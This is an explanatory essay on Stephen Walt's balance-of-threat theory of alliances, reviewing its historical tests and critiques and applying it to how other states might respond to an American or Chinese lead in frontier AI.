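# Balance-of-threat theory and the states that lead in frontier AI

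## What balance-of-threat theory says and what an AI lead is

Balance-of-threat theory is a theory in international relations about how states choose their allies. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist at Harvard, set it out in a 1985 article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, and at greater length in a 1987 book, *The Origins of Alliances*. Its central claim is that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the strongest.

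The claim explained why most of the medium powers of Europe and Asia sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, in the Cold War, and why most of those stayed. If states feared strength as such, these powers should have lined up with the Soviet Union. In 1950 the United States produced roughly 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, according to Walt's *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988). The United States also had a far superior navy and air force, and a clear advantage in atomic weapons it could deliver. By the 1980s the American coalition outproduced the Soviet one by more than three to one and had nearly twice its population, though the two had about equal numbers under arms. China's move towards the West, the most significant change of side in the intervening years, had made the imbalance larger still.

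### Anarchy, balancing and bandwagoning

Walt set out to amend the balance-of-power theory that Kenneth Waltz presented in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz starts from anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states and does not imply disorder. Defense Priorities (2024), a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, describes the consequence as the lack of a world police force. No state can be certain what others intend, so each has to provide for its own defence rather than rely on their goodwill.

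Weak states in such a world have reason to worry about strong ones even when the strong have done nothing wrong yet. They can respond by balancing, which means opposing the state that worries them. In internal balancing, a state builds up its own strength, and in external balancing, it allies with others. Walt (2002), in *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, also includes joint military planning and, at the extreme, starting a war to shift the balance. The opposite of balancing is bandwagoning, which means aligning with the state that poses the danger.

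Waltz expected balancing to prevail. Secondary states, he wrote in a passage that Walt quotes, "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them." Readers often omit his condition that the weaker side must be able to muster enough strength to deter an attack. Walt's 1985 article gives two reasons for the same expectation. A state that joins the dominant power stakes its survival on that power's continued benevolence, so it is safer with partners who cannot dominate it. It will also have more influence on the weaker side, which needs it more.

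Waltz's theory is about the system as a whole. Christensen and Snyder point out in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that it addresses outcomes such as the recurrence of war and the repeated formation of balances, and that it is incomplete when scholars use it to explain the policies of particular states. Walt wanted to explain one of those policies, a given government's choice of one partner over another.

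Much of policy depends on whether states usually balance or bandwagon. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, explains that if bandwagoning is normal, international politics is tightly interconnected and a small local defeat can set off a cascade of defections, whereas if balancing is normal, trouble tends to correct itself region by region and a prudent great power can limit its commitments to places where its core interests are at stake. During the Cold War, American officials mostly believed that bandwagoning was normal. In his book, Walt cites a 1953 National Security Council paper which warned that allies who doubted American strength would be tempted into neutralism, and he traces the long American involvement in Vietnam partly to the same fear. He concluded, on evidence largely from the Middle East, that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning and that the fear was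 exaggerated.

The same dispute applies to any state that pulls ahead of the others. As its lead grows, it gains allies if other states are drawn to strength and loses them if they balance against it. Under Walt's amendment, the outcome depends on more than the size of the lead.

### The four sources of threat

In Walt's account, four things determine how threatening a state appears to others. Each operates with other things being equal.

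**Aggregate power** is a state's total resources, including its population, economy, technology and armed forces. A state with more of these can do more harm, whatever its current plans. Walt uses aggregate power to explain American policy in the first half of the twentieth century. In his account, the United States left other powers to check one another and entered the fighting in 1917 and 1941 only when a single state seemed about to dominate Europe or Asia.

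In Walt's theory, **proximity** is geographic nearness to the threatening state. Armies are hard to send over long distances, so a neighbour is more worrying than an equally strong state on another continent. Iran, for example, bordered the Soviet Union, and Soviet troops stayed there after the Second World War when the British and American contingents had left. The United States was the stronger superpower, but its distance made it attractive as a protector. Walt records that the Shah had already told American officials in 1943 that he would like to see their country's interest in Iran grow.

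**Offensive capability** is the ability to threaten another state's sovereignty or territory at acceptable cost. It is related to aggregate power, but two equally rich states can differ widely in it if one spends on fortresses and the other on tanks. For example, the battle fleet that Germany began building in 1898 threatened Britain, which depended on the sea for food and defence. Britain responded by building more ships and settling its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. German leaders had thought an Anglo-Russian understanding impossible, but Walt notes that their own actions helped bring it about.

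The last source is **perceived intent**, meaning what other states believe a state wants to do with its power, whether or not they are right. Nazi Germany is the standard example. Other states responded sluggishly to Hitler while his ultimate aims were in doubt, and Walt observes that the sluggishness ended once events had removed the doubt. Other governments' view of German power had changed at least as much as the power itself.

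These sources of threat make the Cold War puzzle less strange. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, a magazine column restating the theory, Walt (2026) grants that the United States had more aggregate power. But the Soviet Union was more threatening on the other three sources. It was a neighbour of many of the states in question, had a large army suited to seizing territory, and openly wished to spread communism. The United States lay beyond two oceans and had no territorial ambitions in Europe or Asia.

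### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

A theory based on power alone implies that states will stop joining a coalition once the two sides are roughly even, and will start to worry about the coalition itself if it pulls ahead. Walt's theory allows for very lopsided coalitions, and history has several. His 1988 article reports that Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia dropped out and the United States joined, the coalition's share was 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, which Walt also cites, was even more lopsided.

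The theory also predicts that if two states are equally powerful, the one that seems more aggressive will face more opposition. A leading state therefore has some control over how much opposition it faces. It can choose what forces to build and how to treat other states, though it cannot easily change its size or location.

Bandwagoning remains possible when a state is weak or has no available allies. A weak state adds little to a defensive coalition but can suffer badly for joining it, so it has an incentive to side with the likely winner. A state without allies must either accommodate the threatening state or fight alone. Going by Wohlforth's (2002) description in *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World*, Europe in 1811 met both conditions. Napoleon's France had defeated five coalitions, the small countries of the continent had no choice but to go along with it, and only Britain was still actively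 opposing it.

Walt gives no formula for weighing the four sources of threat against each other, so the theory does not settle whether a very strong state that is distant and apparently friendly is more threatening than a weaker one that is close and hostile. He concedes that a "balance of threats" would be difficult to measure, but replies that the balance of power is too. The theory also does not specify when or how states will respond. In his 2026 column, Walt attributes American allies' slowness to push back against Washington to the harm that cutting ties would do them and the usual difficulty of getting many states to act together. Governments in that position often hedge, keeping ties with both sides so as not to depend on either. Because the theory is built around the choice between balancing and bandwagoning, it is less useful for predicting how long they will keep hedging.

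Waltz's condition that the weaker side be strong enough to deter attack would fail if one state were so far ahead that no coalition could deter it. Joining the weaker side would then no longer make states safer, and they would lose much of their reason to balance. Writers on AI call such a position a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and maintain that position. Whether AI could produce one is contested. Balance-of-threat theory should still apply to any smaller lead.

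### What it means to lead in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, analyse documents and plan tasks, unlike programs built for a single job. An AI lead is a state's advantage over others in building, running or using such systems. The United States and China are the two serious contenders for that lead.

Analysts measure an AI lead in different ways, and the results do not always match. They can count the months until a rival produces a model as good as the leader's current best, compare two models' scores on the same tests on the same day, or add up the computing power in each country. A six-month lead may be trivial when progress is slow and very large when it is fast.

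What a state leads in matters more for the question of threat. It may lead in building models, which requires skilled researchers, data and a great deal of computing power for training, the process by which a model acquires its abilities. This kind of lead can be short-lived, because rivals can hire away the researchers, imitate the methods or steal the finished model. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so other countries can use them without having built them.

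A different kind of lead is owning computing power, which consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. These take years to accumulate and cannot be copied over a network. They also determine how much work a state can get out of a model, because every running copy occupies chips. But the owner may be in a different country from the data centre. An American firm's data centre in a third country is within reach of that country's police and courts.

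A state can also lead in using AI across its economy and armed forces. It does so when its factories, laboratories, ministries and military units have reorganised their work around AI and get more out of it than others do, even if it built none of the models itself. The history of the tank shows how far invention, ownership and use can diverge. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, and France in 1940 had at least as many as Germany, but it was the German army that had worked out how to fight with them.

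A foreign government will not fear all three equally. A better model that a neighbour's air force already uses is much closer to what Walt meant by offensive capability than the same model in a laboratory, where it is only a potential threat.

### Why a firm's lead counts as a state's

Walt's theory concerns states, but private companies build most frontier models and own most of the chips, so one could object to speaking of a state's lead at all. These companies have customers, shareholders and staff in many countries, and they do not always do what their governments would like. In 2018, for instance, Google decided not to renew a contract for analysing military drone footage after its employees protested.

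Foreign governments nevertheless tend to treat such companies as extensions of their home states, and they have reason to, since a firm is subject to its home government's law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make firms put defence orders ahead of others, and in October 2022 Washington restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, against the commercial interest of the American companies that designed them. Foreign governments cannot easily tell how often a state will use such powers, and under anarchy the cautious assumption is that it will use them when the stakes are high enough.

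Australia acted on that assumption in 2018, when it excluded from its 5G mobile networks any supplier likely to be subject to a foreign government's directions. The rule shut out the Chinese company Huawei, which describes itself as owned by its employees. The Chinese government's ability to give Huawei orders was enough to exclude the company, without any finding that it had done harm.

Private ownership does make some difference. A government must obtain a firm's technology before using it, which takes time and may meet resistance, and a company that serves foreign customers well gives them a reason to want it to succeed. But these factors affect only how quickly and willingly a firm would share its lead with the state, and defence planners in other countries will probably discount both.

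Other states can attribute an AI lead to Washington or Beijing and respond to it. Which of Walt's four sources of threat the lead raises may well differ between a country that borders China and one that an American alliance has protected for decades. It may also depend on whether the leader is ahead in building AI, in the computing power to run it, or in putting it to use.

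## How well the theory explains past alliances

Testing balance-of-threat theory requires finding out whether states that face a dangerous power usually oppose it or join it, and whether they are responding to Walt's four sources of threat together or only to power. Scholars have looked for evidence in diplomatic history, in great-power coalitions over five centuries and in statistical studies of treaties.

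### Balancing in the Middle East, 1955 to 1979

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt studied the alliances that Middle Eastern governments formed between 1955 and 1979. He included informal security cooperation as well as signed treaties, because many governments in the region worked together without a formal pact. He used the diplomatic record to judge each government's reasons for forming an alliance, and compared five possible explanations: balancing, bandwagoning, shared ideology, foreign aid, and penetration, which means one state's manipulation of another's politics through lobbying, propaganda or sympathetic officials.

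Walt found that balancing predominated and concluded that threats explained the alliances better than ideology, aid or penetration did. Stuenkel (2013) endorses this conclusion in *Book review*.

Egypt was central to many of these alignments. When Egypt and Syria merged into the United Arab Republic in February 1958, the kings of Jordan and Iraq announced a federation of their own two weeks later. In 1962 Egypt sent troops to Yemen to support a republican coup, and Saudi Arabia and Jordan, whose ruling families had been rivals since the 1920s, drew closer. After Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, the Saudis had less to fear from Cairo and began to subsidise it.

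Shared ideology and foreign aid explain alliances in the same period less well than threat does. In 1963 the governments of Egypt, Syria and Iraq all called for a single Arab state, but their talks on forming one collapsed within months. The Soviet Union had armed Egypt for years, but President Anwar Sadat sent most Soviet military advisers home in 1972 and then turned to the United States.

Walt both devised the theory and judged the motives, which weakens the study, and some critics call his coding circular. The region was also unusually favourable to balancing. Both superpowers were looking for clients there, so a government that felt threatened could usually find a protector. Walt expects states to bandwagon when they lack allies, but that situation was rare in the region. Eastern Europe in the 1930s was different, and Walt himself counts the Nazi-Soviet Pact and the alignment of several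 East European states with Germany as bandwagoning. The share of balancing he found in one region over 25 years may therefore not hold elsewhere.

*Unity in Action*, a later article on the same region, relied on recorded events rather than judgements about motives. It used two datasets of cooperative and hostile acts between governments, one covering 1948 to 1978 and the other 1966 to 1993. It analysed them with factor analysis, a statistical technique that can pick out groups of states whose behaviour follows a common pattern. It found that Arab alignments against Israel were strong and long-lasting, though not permanent, and attributed this to ideology more than Walt would. The inference is only partly convincing, because Walt's theory also predicts that Egypt, Syria and Jordan would align against a neighbour that had repeatedly beaten them in war. The theory has more difficulty explaining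 why Morocco, about 3,500 kilometres away, sent troops to fight Israel in 1973.

### Weak states beside a superpower

Walt's 1988 article, *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*, examines Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. These cases are a harder test of whether weak states balance, because all four states were close to the Soviet Union and much weaker than it, and two bordered it. Walt compares their behavior with three predictions: that states oppose the strongest power, that they side with it, and that they oppose the most threatening power.

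Iran and Turkey both aligned with the United States, the stronger superpower. This counts against the idea that states oppose the strongest power, but it doesn't show whether the two governments wanted to join the stronger side or feared Moscow, since either motive would have led them to choose Washington. To tell these motives apart, Walt needed evidence about what the governments feared and whether they acted before they could count on American help.

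The best evidence of this kind comes from Iran in 1946. Two breakaway republics, one Azerbaijani and one Kurdish, had appeared in the north, which Soviet troops still occupied. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, at first seemed to be giving way. He agreed to an oil concession for the Soviet Union and in August invited three members of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, into his cabinet. But he had made the concession conditional on ratification by parliament, which could not be elected until Soviet troops had left. Parliament later rejected it. In early October the American under-secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was still saying that Iran's independence was primarily Iran's own responsibility. The Shah ordered Qavam to remove the Tudeh ministers on 17 October, eleven days before Washington announced a sale of military equipment on 28 October.

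The order of events supports Walt but is not conclusive. Iran turned against the Soviet side before it had a firm American commitment. However, Walt notes that several historians credit the American ambassador, George Allen, who had privately pressed both Qavam and the Shah to act. On their account, Iran may have acted on an informal promise of support. Walt replies that Allen had little to offer at the time and was still asking Washington for instructions that would let him offer more. He also cites the Shah's remark to President Truman in 1949 that Iran had "always fought Russia with her bare hands."

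Turkey is a similar case. It moved to the Allied side late in the Second World War, when Germany was losing. Walt reads this as an attempt to secure British or American support against the Soviet Union, though it can also look like a small state joining the winners. Turkey's later conduct makes his reading more plausible. In 1946 Moscow proposed joint control of the Turkish Straits, which would have allowed Soviet bases there. The Turkish government said it would resist even if it had to fight alone, though some American officials doubted that it would. Turkey later fought in the Korean War and overcame British and French objections to its joining NATO. It improved relations with Moscow after quarrels with Washington over Cyprus in the 1960s and 1970s but stayed in the alliance.

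India's main worries were its neighbours Pakistan and China, which threatened it more than either superpower did. When border clashes with China grew into a war in 1962, India begged the United States to intervene, until China's sudden withdrawal made the request irrelevant. India took arms from both superpowers after the war began, with $92 million worth coming from the United States between 1962 and 1965 and $130 million worth from the Soviet Union between 1962 and May 1964. In 1971, India signed a treaty with the Soviet Union because it expected war with Pakistan and wanted to deter China from helping Pakistan. The Soviet Union supplied 82% of India's arms imports between 1976 and 1980, but India still bought British-French and French combat aircraft and rejected Soviet proposals for a collective security system in Asia. Pakistan looked to the United States and later to China for help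 against India, which was a much closer danger than the Soviet Union.

The theory did worst on Iran after the 1979 revolution. The new government broke with the United States even though the Soviet Union bordered Iran. Walt replied that ideology often matters more to revolutionary governments, but he expected its influence to fade and the Soviet Union's proximity to push Iran back towards at least amicable relations with Washington. Instead, Iran's parliamentary speaker, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, went to Moscow in 1989 and came back with arms deals. The Soviet Union collapsed two years later, so the prediction was never tested over the period Walt had allowed.

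The four cases also limit what Walt could show about the sources of threat. For Iran and Turkey, proximity, offensive capability and intent all pointed to the Soviet Union. He could therefore show that aggregate power alone gives the wrong prediction, but not how much each of the other three sources contributed.

### Land powers and sea powers

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) examines great-power coalitions over the past five centuries, comparing what happened when one state dominated on land in Europe with what happened when one dominated at sea across the world. Coalitions frequently formed against the leading power in Europe, including the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany.

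At sea, by contrast, coalitions against the leading power became fewer and smaller as naval power became more concentrated. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups. Many scholars had thought balance-of-power theory could not easily explain why no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War. Levy and Thompson replied that the theory describes Europe and perhaps some other continents, and that no one should have expected it to apply to the leading sea power.

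Levy and Thompson's explanation is that a large army can cross a border, occupy territory and replace a government. Sea powers have smaller armies and less reason to invade, since they build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. Other states may resent the terms of that trade, but they resent conquest much more. The leading sea power can also offer them access to its markets and support against a threatening neighbour. It is a greater danger to other sea powers than to the strongest states on land.

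Of all the tests, this one comes closest to isolating offensive capability, and it supports Walt. Two similarly dominant states can meet very different responses depending on what their forces can do to others. There are exceptions, such as when France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain, then the leading naval power, during the American War of Independence. But Levy and Thompson claim only that such coalitions are rarer at sea than on land.

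David Blagden, a British scholar of international security, later objected that geography might explain the result. Leading sea powers have usually been islands or have lain across an ocean from the other great powers. Britain and the United States may have seemed less dangerous because water separated them from everyone else, whatever forces they had. In Walt's terms, the finding would then reflect proximity rather than offensive capability.

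Part of the answer is that sea powers, as Levy and Thompson describe them, want markets, which gives them less reason to seize a great power's territory even where they could. The Dutch Republic, which Levy and Thompson count as the leading sea power of the seventeenth century, is a rough test because it was on the continent. In 1672 France invaded it by land while England, its main rival at sea, attacked its fleet. Naval leadership did not protect a state with an exposed land border, which helps Blagden's case. But by the following year Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor were fighting on the Dutch side because they were more worried about France, so the coalition formed against the leading land power. The two explanations are hard to separate because there are so few leading sea powers to study, and two of the most important were sheltered by water.

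The objection affects what to expect from any new kind of lead. If the type of force explains the pattern, a state whose AI lead brings mainly commercial advantages could expect many partners, even among its neighbours. If distance explains it, the same lead would worry nearby states more than distant ones.

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that Europe's great powers systematically balanced against leading land powers that were approaching dominance, but not against weaker leaders. A state could therefore be the strongest in Europe for some time without provoking a coalition. They also warn that the European and global systems of the last five centuries had distinctive arrangements that probably do not generalise. In ancient China, by contrast, the state of Qin conquered its rivals one after another and had unified the country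 by 221 BC, although they had repeatedly formed coalitions against it.

Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, gives geography an even larger role. He objects that Walt and other realists assume a state faces one important threat at a time. In his account, European great powers had to worry about both a potential hegemon and their ordinary neighbours. Opposing the hegemon used up forces a state might need against a neighbour and gave that neighbour a chance to ally with the hegemon. A great power would therefore balance when doing so did not expose it too much to its neighbours. If balancing left it too exposed and the hegemon seemed unlikely to take over the whole continent, siding with the hegemon was safer.

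The same reasoning helps explain the alliances of some smaller states. Bavaria allied with Napoleon in 1805, when the nearer danger was Austria, which invaded it that September. The alliance can be seen as bandwagoning with the strongest state in Europe, but it also balanced against Austria.

Frendem tested his theory on European cases from 1683 to 1913, using case studies and alliance data, and reports that it predicts the behaviour of individual great powers very accurately. His results support the role of proximity more directly than Walt's do. But he was testing his own theory rather than Walt's, and only on European great powers before the First World War. Because his theory uses power and location but leaves out intent, his results also cannot show how much including intent would have improved its predictions.

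### Threats and treaties

The findings of case studies depend heavily on which cases a scholar picks. Statistical studies avoid some of this problem by checking, across many states and years, whether states under greater threat sign more alliances. Their results have been less clear than Walt's work would suggest. Edry, Johnson and Leeds observe in *Threats at Home and Abroad* (2021) that earlier research had difficulty finding any consistent relationship between external threat and alliance formation. Johnson had already examined that relationship in a 2017 article.

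Edry, Johnson and Leeds attribute the inconsistency to studies leaving out threats from rebels and other armed groups. Many of the military threats that leaders face come from these groups, often with support from abroad, so a study that looks only at hostile states will miss the reason for many alliances. They therefore examined both kinds of threat in the alliances that states formed between 1946 and 2009, and separated those alliances by what the members had promised.

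External threats led states to form defence pacts, in which each member promises to fight if another is attacked. Internal threats, meaning conditions that make civil war more likely, led to consultation pacts, whose members promise to confer in a crisis. When an internal conflict was especially likely to draw in other countries, states also signed neutrality and non-aggression pacts. In a 1984 agreement, for example, Mozambique and South Africa each promised to stop helping the other's armed opponents. Mozambique could not have defeated South Africa, but it could hope that the agreement would cut off the rebels' supplies.

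The result on defence pacts is the best statistical support for the idea that threatened states look for allies. It is weaker support for Walt's version, because most of his theory is about whom states ally with, and a defence pact is not always an act of balancing. In 1948, for example, Finland signed a treaty of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union, the state it had most reason to fear.

Treaties also give an incomplete picture of alignment. The United States and Israel have cooperated closely for decades without a mutual defence treaty, and loose arrangements are common across the Middle East. A count of new treaties leaves out the years in which allies decide to stay together, which make up most of NATO's history. Causation can also run in both directions, since having a strong ally may reduce the threats a state faces.

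### Threats to a regime and threats to a country

A debate over the Persian Gulf has also centred on internal threats. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman founded the Gulf Cooperation Council in May 1981, two years after Iran's revolution and eight months after Iraq invaded Iran. In a 1996 article, the political scientist David Priess used balance-of-threat theory to explain the council's founding. He presented the work as an interpretive case study, which uses a theory to make sense of an event and is not designed to refute the theory.

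Saudi Arabia and Kuwait sided with Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War and lent it tens of billions of dollars, even though Iraq was at least as dangerous as Iran in aggregate power, proximity and offensive capability. Iraq had a large army, bordered both countries, and had just invaded Iran. Iran's armed forces were in disorder after the revolution, but its leaders were calling monarchy un-Islamic and urging people in the Gulf to follow Iran's example.

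Gregory Gause, an American specialist on the Gulf, used such choices to criticise the theory more broadly. In *Balancing What?*, an article on alliance decisions in the region between 1971 and 1991, he found that rulers worried more about whether a foreign state could stir up opposition to them at home than about its power, nearness or offensive capability. On Gause's account, a government may align with the militarily stronger of two neighbours if the weaker one is more likely to bring the government down.

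Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 complicates both sides of the debate. Kuwait's rulers had discounted the danger from Iraq and helped to finance the army that drove them out. Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf monarchies then turned against Iraq at once, as Walt would expect. Jordan did not join them, although it bordered Iraq and was far weaker. King Hussein's position at home explains this better than the military balance does. Many Jordanians sympathised with Saddam Hussein, and the king would have risked serious unrest by joining an American-led war against him.

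Defenders of Walt can reasonably answer that a foreign government's wish to overthrow a ruler is hostile intent, but this makes perceived intent a very broad category. The danger in these cases also depended on how secure the ruler was, a fact about the threatened state that Walt's list does not include.

### The evidence for each source of threat

These tests give good support to Walt's claim that states do not simply oppose the strongest power, but support for each of his four sources of threat varies widely.

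Aggregate power has the longest historical record, and its effect depends the most on circumstances. Great powers in Europe opposed a dominant land power when it came close to controlling the continent, but not reliably before that, and great powers elsewhere tended to join the leading sea power. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much opposition a leading state will meet. The evidence for proximity is more consistent. Proximity fits the cases of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, as well as Frendem's European great powers, and anyone can measure it on a map without knowing which alliance followed. States sometimes ignore proximity, as Morocco did when it took part in the 1973 war and the Gulf monarchies did when they sided with Iraq.

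The main evidence on offensive capability is the contrast between armies and navies. This contrast strongly suggests that something about sea powers makes them less alarming, but Blagden's objection applies, because the states with navies were mostly also the ones separated from their rivals by water. A better test would compare states at the same distance from their rivals that had invested in different kinds of force.

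Perceived intent is the worst measured of the four sources of threat. Scholars can count soldiers and ships and look up distances, but they have mostly had to infer intent from what leaders said and did, often already knowing which alliance resulted. Levy and Thompson attribute aims to whole classes of states, and Frendem leaves intent out of his theory. Yet the theory relies most on intent in cases where predictions based on the other three sources would be wrong, as in the Gulf in 1981. A fair test would have to establish what governments believed about each other from records made before they chose their allies.

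## Whether the concept of threat is too loose to test

Some critics of balance-of-threat theory think "threat" is so broad a concept that the theory could fit almost any alliance, so the alliances it explains are little evidence for it. In their view, better records would not solve this problem. They make three complaints: Walt did not say how much each source of threat counts, scholars can infer hostile intent from the alliance that the intent is meant to explain, and adding intent made the theory no longer realist.

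### Four sources and no weights

Walt acknowledges that he does not assign weights to the sources of threat. *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior in the Realm of Emerging Technologies* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024) quotes his statement in *The Origins of Alliances* that nobody can determine in advance which source will matter most in a given case, only that "all of them are likely to play a role." He also expects perceptions of intent to be especially important in the choice of allies, so researchers know to examine intent but not how much weight to give it.

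In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) call the lack of a clear weighting among power, geography and perceived intent a source of fundamental indeterminacy in Walt's theory. Their example is Cold War Europe, where geography and perceived intent outweighed American power. They ask how anyone could judge, even in principle, whether that result confirms the theory. If Western Europe had sided with Moscow, a defender of the theory could have said that American power had mattered most.

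An invented example shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose a secondary state faces two leaders, A and B, and an analyst scores each from 0 to 1 on the four sources of threat. A is stronger and has more offensive capability, but it is far away and seems fairly friendly. B is closer and more hostile.

| | Power | Proximity | Offence | Hostile intent | Threat with equal weights | Threat with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 |
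|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Leader B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If each source of threat has a weight of 0.25, B is the greater threat, and the theory predicts that the state will align with A. If power and offensive capability count for 0.4 each and the other two for 0.1 each, A's score becomes 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.81, while B's stays at 0.70. The theory now predicts that the state will align with B, although neither leader has changed. An analyst who picks the weights after seeing the alignment can make the theory fit either outcome.

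This can happen without extreme weights. Suppose power and offensive capability have the same weight, and proximity and intent share another. The ranking flips once power and offensive capability each count for more than about 0.32, and Walt's account does not rule out weights on either side of that figure. Adding the scores is also a choice. With equal weights, an extremely hostile state with no power would score 0.25, although it could not hurt anyone. Multiplying intent by capability would avoid that result, but Walt does not specify either kind of formula.

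The theory still makes some predictions that don't require weighting the four sources of threat. A leader that scores higher than its rival on all four is the greater threat under any weighting. The theory also predicts that a rise in any one source will produce more opposition if the others stay the same. The historical contrast between land powers and sea powers tests this second prediction, though imperfectly, because distance varied too.

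The complaint that threat is too loose a concept to test is justified when the sources of threat conflict, as they did in Cold War Europe. An East Asian government comparing the American and Chinese leads in AI would face the same conflict if the stronger leader were also the more distant one. Balance-of-threat theory would make no prediction about that government until someone specified how much weight to give each source.

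### Inferring intent from the alliance

Fixing the weights would not resolve the charge of circularity. Suppose a scholar sees a state ally against B, infers that the state thought B hostile, and then cites B's hostility to explain the alliance. No alliance could count against a theory used this way.

This can easily happen with the same invented scores. With equal weights, the theory predicts alignment with A. Suppose the state aligns with B instead. The analyst decides that the state must have seen more hostility in A than outsiders realised, and raises A's score for intent from 0.3 to 0.8. A's total rises to 0.725, just above B's 0.70, so the theory now predicts alignment with B.

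In a 2000 exchange of letters with Legro and Moravcsik, Wohlforth argued that decision-makers' own assessments capture real power better than the crude measures political scientists commonly use. Legro and Moravcsik asked how anyone could know this without an accurate measure of power, except by reasoning backwards from outcomes. The problem is worse for perceived intent than for power, because perceived intent consists entirely of what people think and includes nothing like factories or soldiers, which exist whatever anyone thinks of them.

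Walt's own method was not circular in principle, because it relied on the diplomatic record and the order of events. The charge of circularity is more serious when someone applies the theory quickly to a familiar case. For example, someone might claim that other states were slow to oppose Hitler because they doubted how far he meant to go. If their slowness were the only evidence of their doubt, the explanation would be circular.

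In September 1938, after meeting Hitler, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain told his sister in a private letter that Hitler had struck him as a man who would keep his word. German troops occupied Prague the following March, and Britain guaranteed Poland's independence two weeks later. Because Chamberlain wrote the letter before either event and had no need to justify a policy to his sister, it is evidence of how he perceived Hitler's intent that does not depend on what Britain did next.

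Reliable evidence of how a government judged an adversary's intent before choosing its allies is rare. Governments often describe an adversary as hostile to justify an alliance they have already made, so public statements made after the choice are of little use. Alliances can also change beliefs, because a government that joins a coalition begins to receive its partners' intelligence and may come to share their suspicions. The state on the other side may also respond by behaving worse. So even an honest account of an adversary's intent may describe an effect of the alliance rather than a reason for it.

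Researchers who apply the theory to technology have dealt with the difficulty of measuring intent in different ways. Papageorgiou and colleagues call aggressive intentions the most undertheorised element of Walt's theory and the hardest to measure. They studied China between 2017 and 2023 and used covert operations, including cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation, as an indicator of its intent. Others, including some who studied 5G networks, left intent out because they considered it nearly impossible to measure.

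Covert operations are a better indicator of threat than the alliance itself, since a hacking campaign takes place whether or not its victim later joins a coalition. But they show only how a state behaves, and other states can react to the same behavior very differently. In 2013, newspapers reported that American intelligence had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Germany protested but did not start to treat the United States as an enemy. Much of what the public knows about such operations also comes from government accusations, and a government already aligned with Washington is probably readier to accuse Beijing, so alignment can still influence the indicator.

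Papageorgiou and colleagues describe their study as a plausibility probe, a preliminary check on whether a theory is worth testing. They examined how the United States and other Western countries responded to China. To test the theory, they would also have had to study countries that saw little hostility in China and check whether those countries did less to oppose it.

### Whether the theory is still realist

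Realism is the family of theories that explain international politics mainly by states' struggle for power and security under anarchy. Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, argues that realists have preserved it by amending it whenever the evidence went against them. He takes his standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who judged series of theories because scholars can save any single theory from contrary evidence by adding an assumption. An amendment is progressive if it correctly predicts something unexpected, and degenerating if it only explains away the evidence that prompted it.

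By this standard, Vasquez considers Walt's amendment degenerating. He thinks Walt's findings refuted Waltz's theory, which Walt said he was refining, and that the phrase "balance of threat" disguised this. Walt introduced the concept along with his findings, and according to Vasquez it pointed to no facts beyond them. Those findings can't test the amended theory, because Walt already knew them when he amended it. Vasquez adds that scholars hardly need realism to know that states oppose threats to themselves when they can.

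In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller objected that Waltz had looked at alliances from the standpoint of states that want to keep what they have. A state that wants more may bandwagon, joining the stronger side for a share of the gains, as Italy did in June 1940 when it declared war on a France that Germany had almost defeated. Schweller argued that bandwagoning is more common than balancing. In a later book, quoted by Legro and Moravcsik, he wrote that alignment depends most on "the compatibility of political goals, not imbalances of power or threat." Vasquez complains that *Bandwagoning for Profit* made realism even harder to test, because realists can now claim support whether states balance against power, balance against threat or join the stronger side.

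Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, replied that historians and philosophers of science had largely rejected Lakatos's model. He also argued that Vasquez had mistaken disagreement among realists for decay, and had missed the progress in their work because he had not considered all the relevant literature. Walt added that Vasquez's reading of Lakatos would require scholars to abandon most, if not all, social science theory. He called the treatment of his own work "inconsistent and demonstrably inaccurate."

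Walt's point about disagreement is convincing. He and Schweller both call themselves realists, but they cannot both be right about which behaviour is more common, so evidence for Schweller counts against Walt. Vasquez accepts that evidence can falsify any one version of realism. He objects that the wider tradition survives regardless, but that matters less to someone who wants to know how states will respond to an AI lead. Legro and Moravcsik agree with much of Vasquez's analysis but side with Walt on this point.

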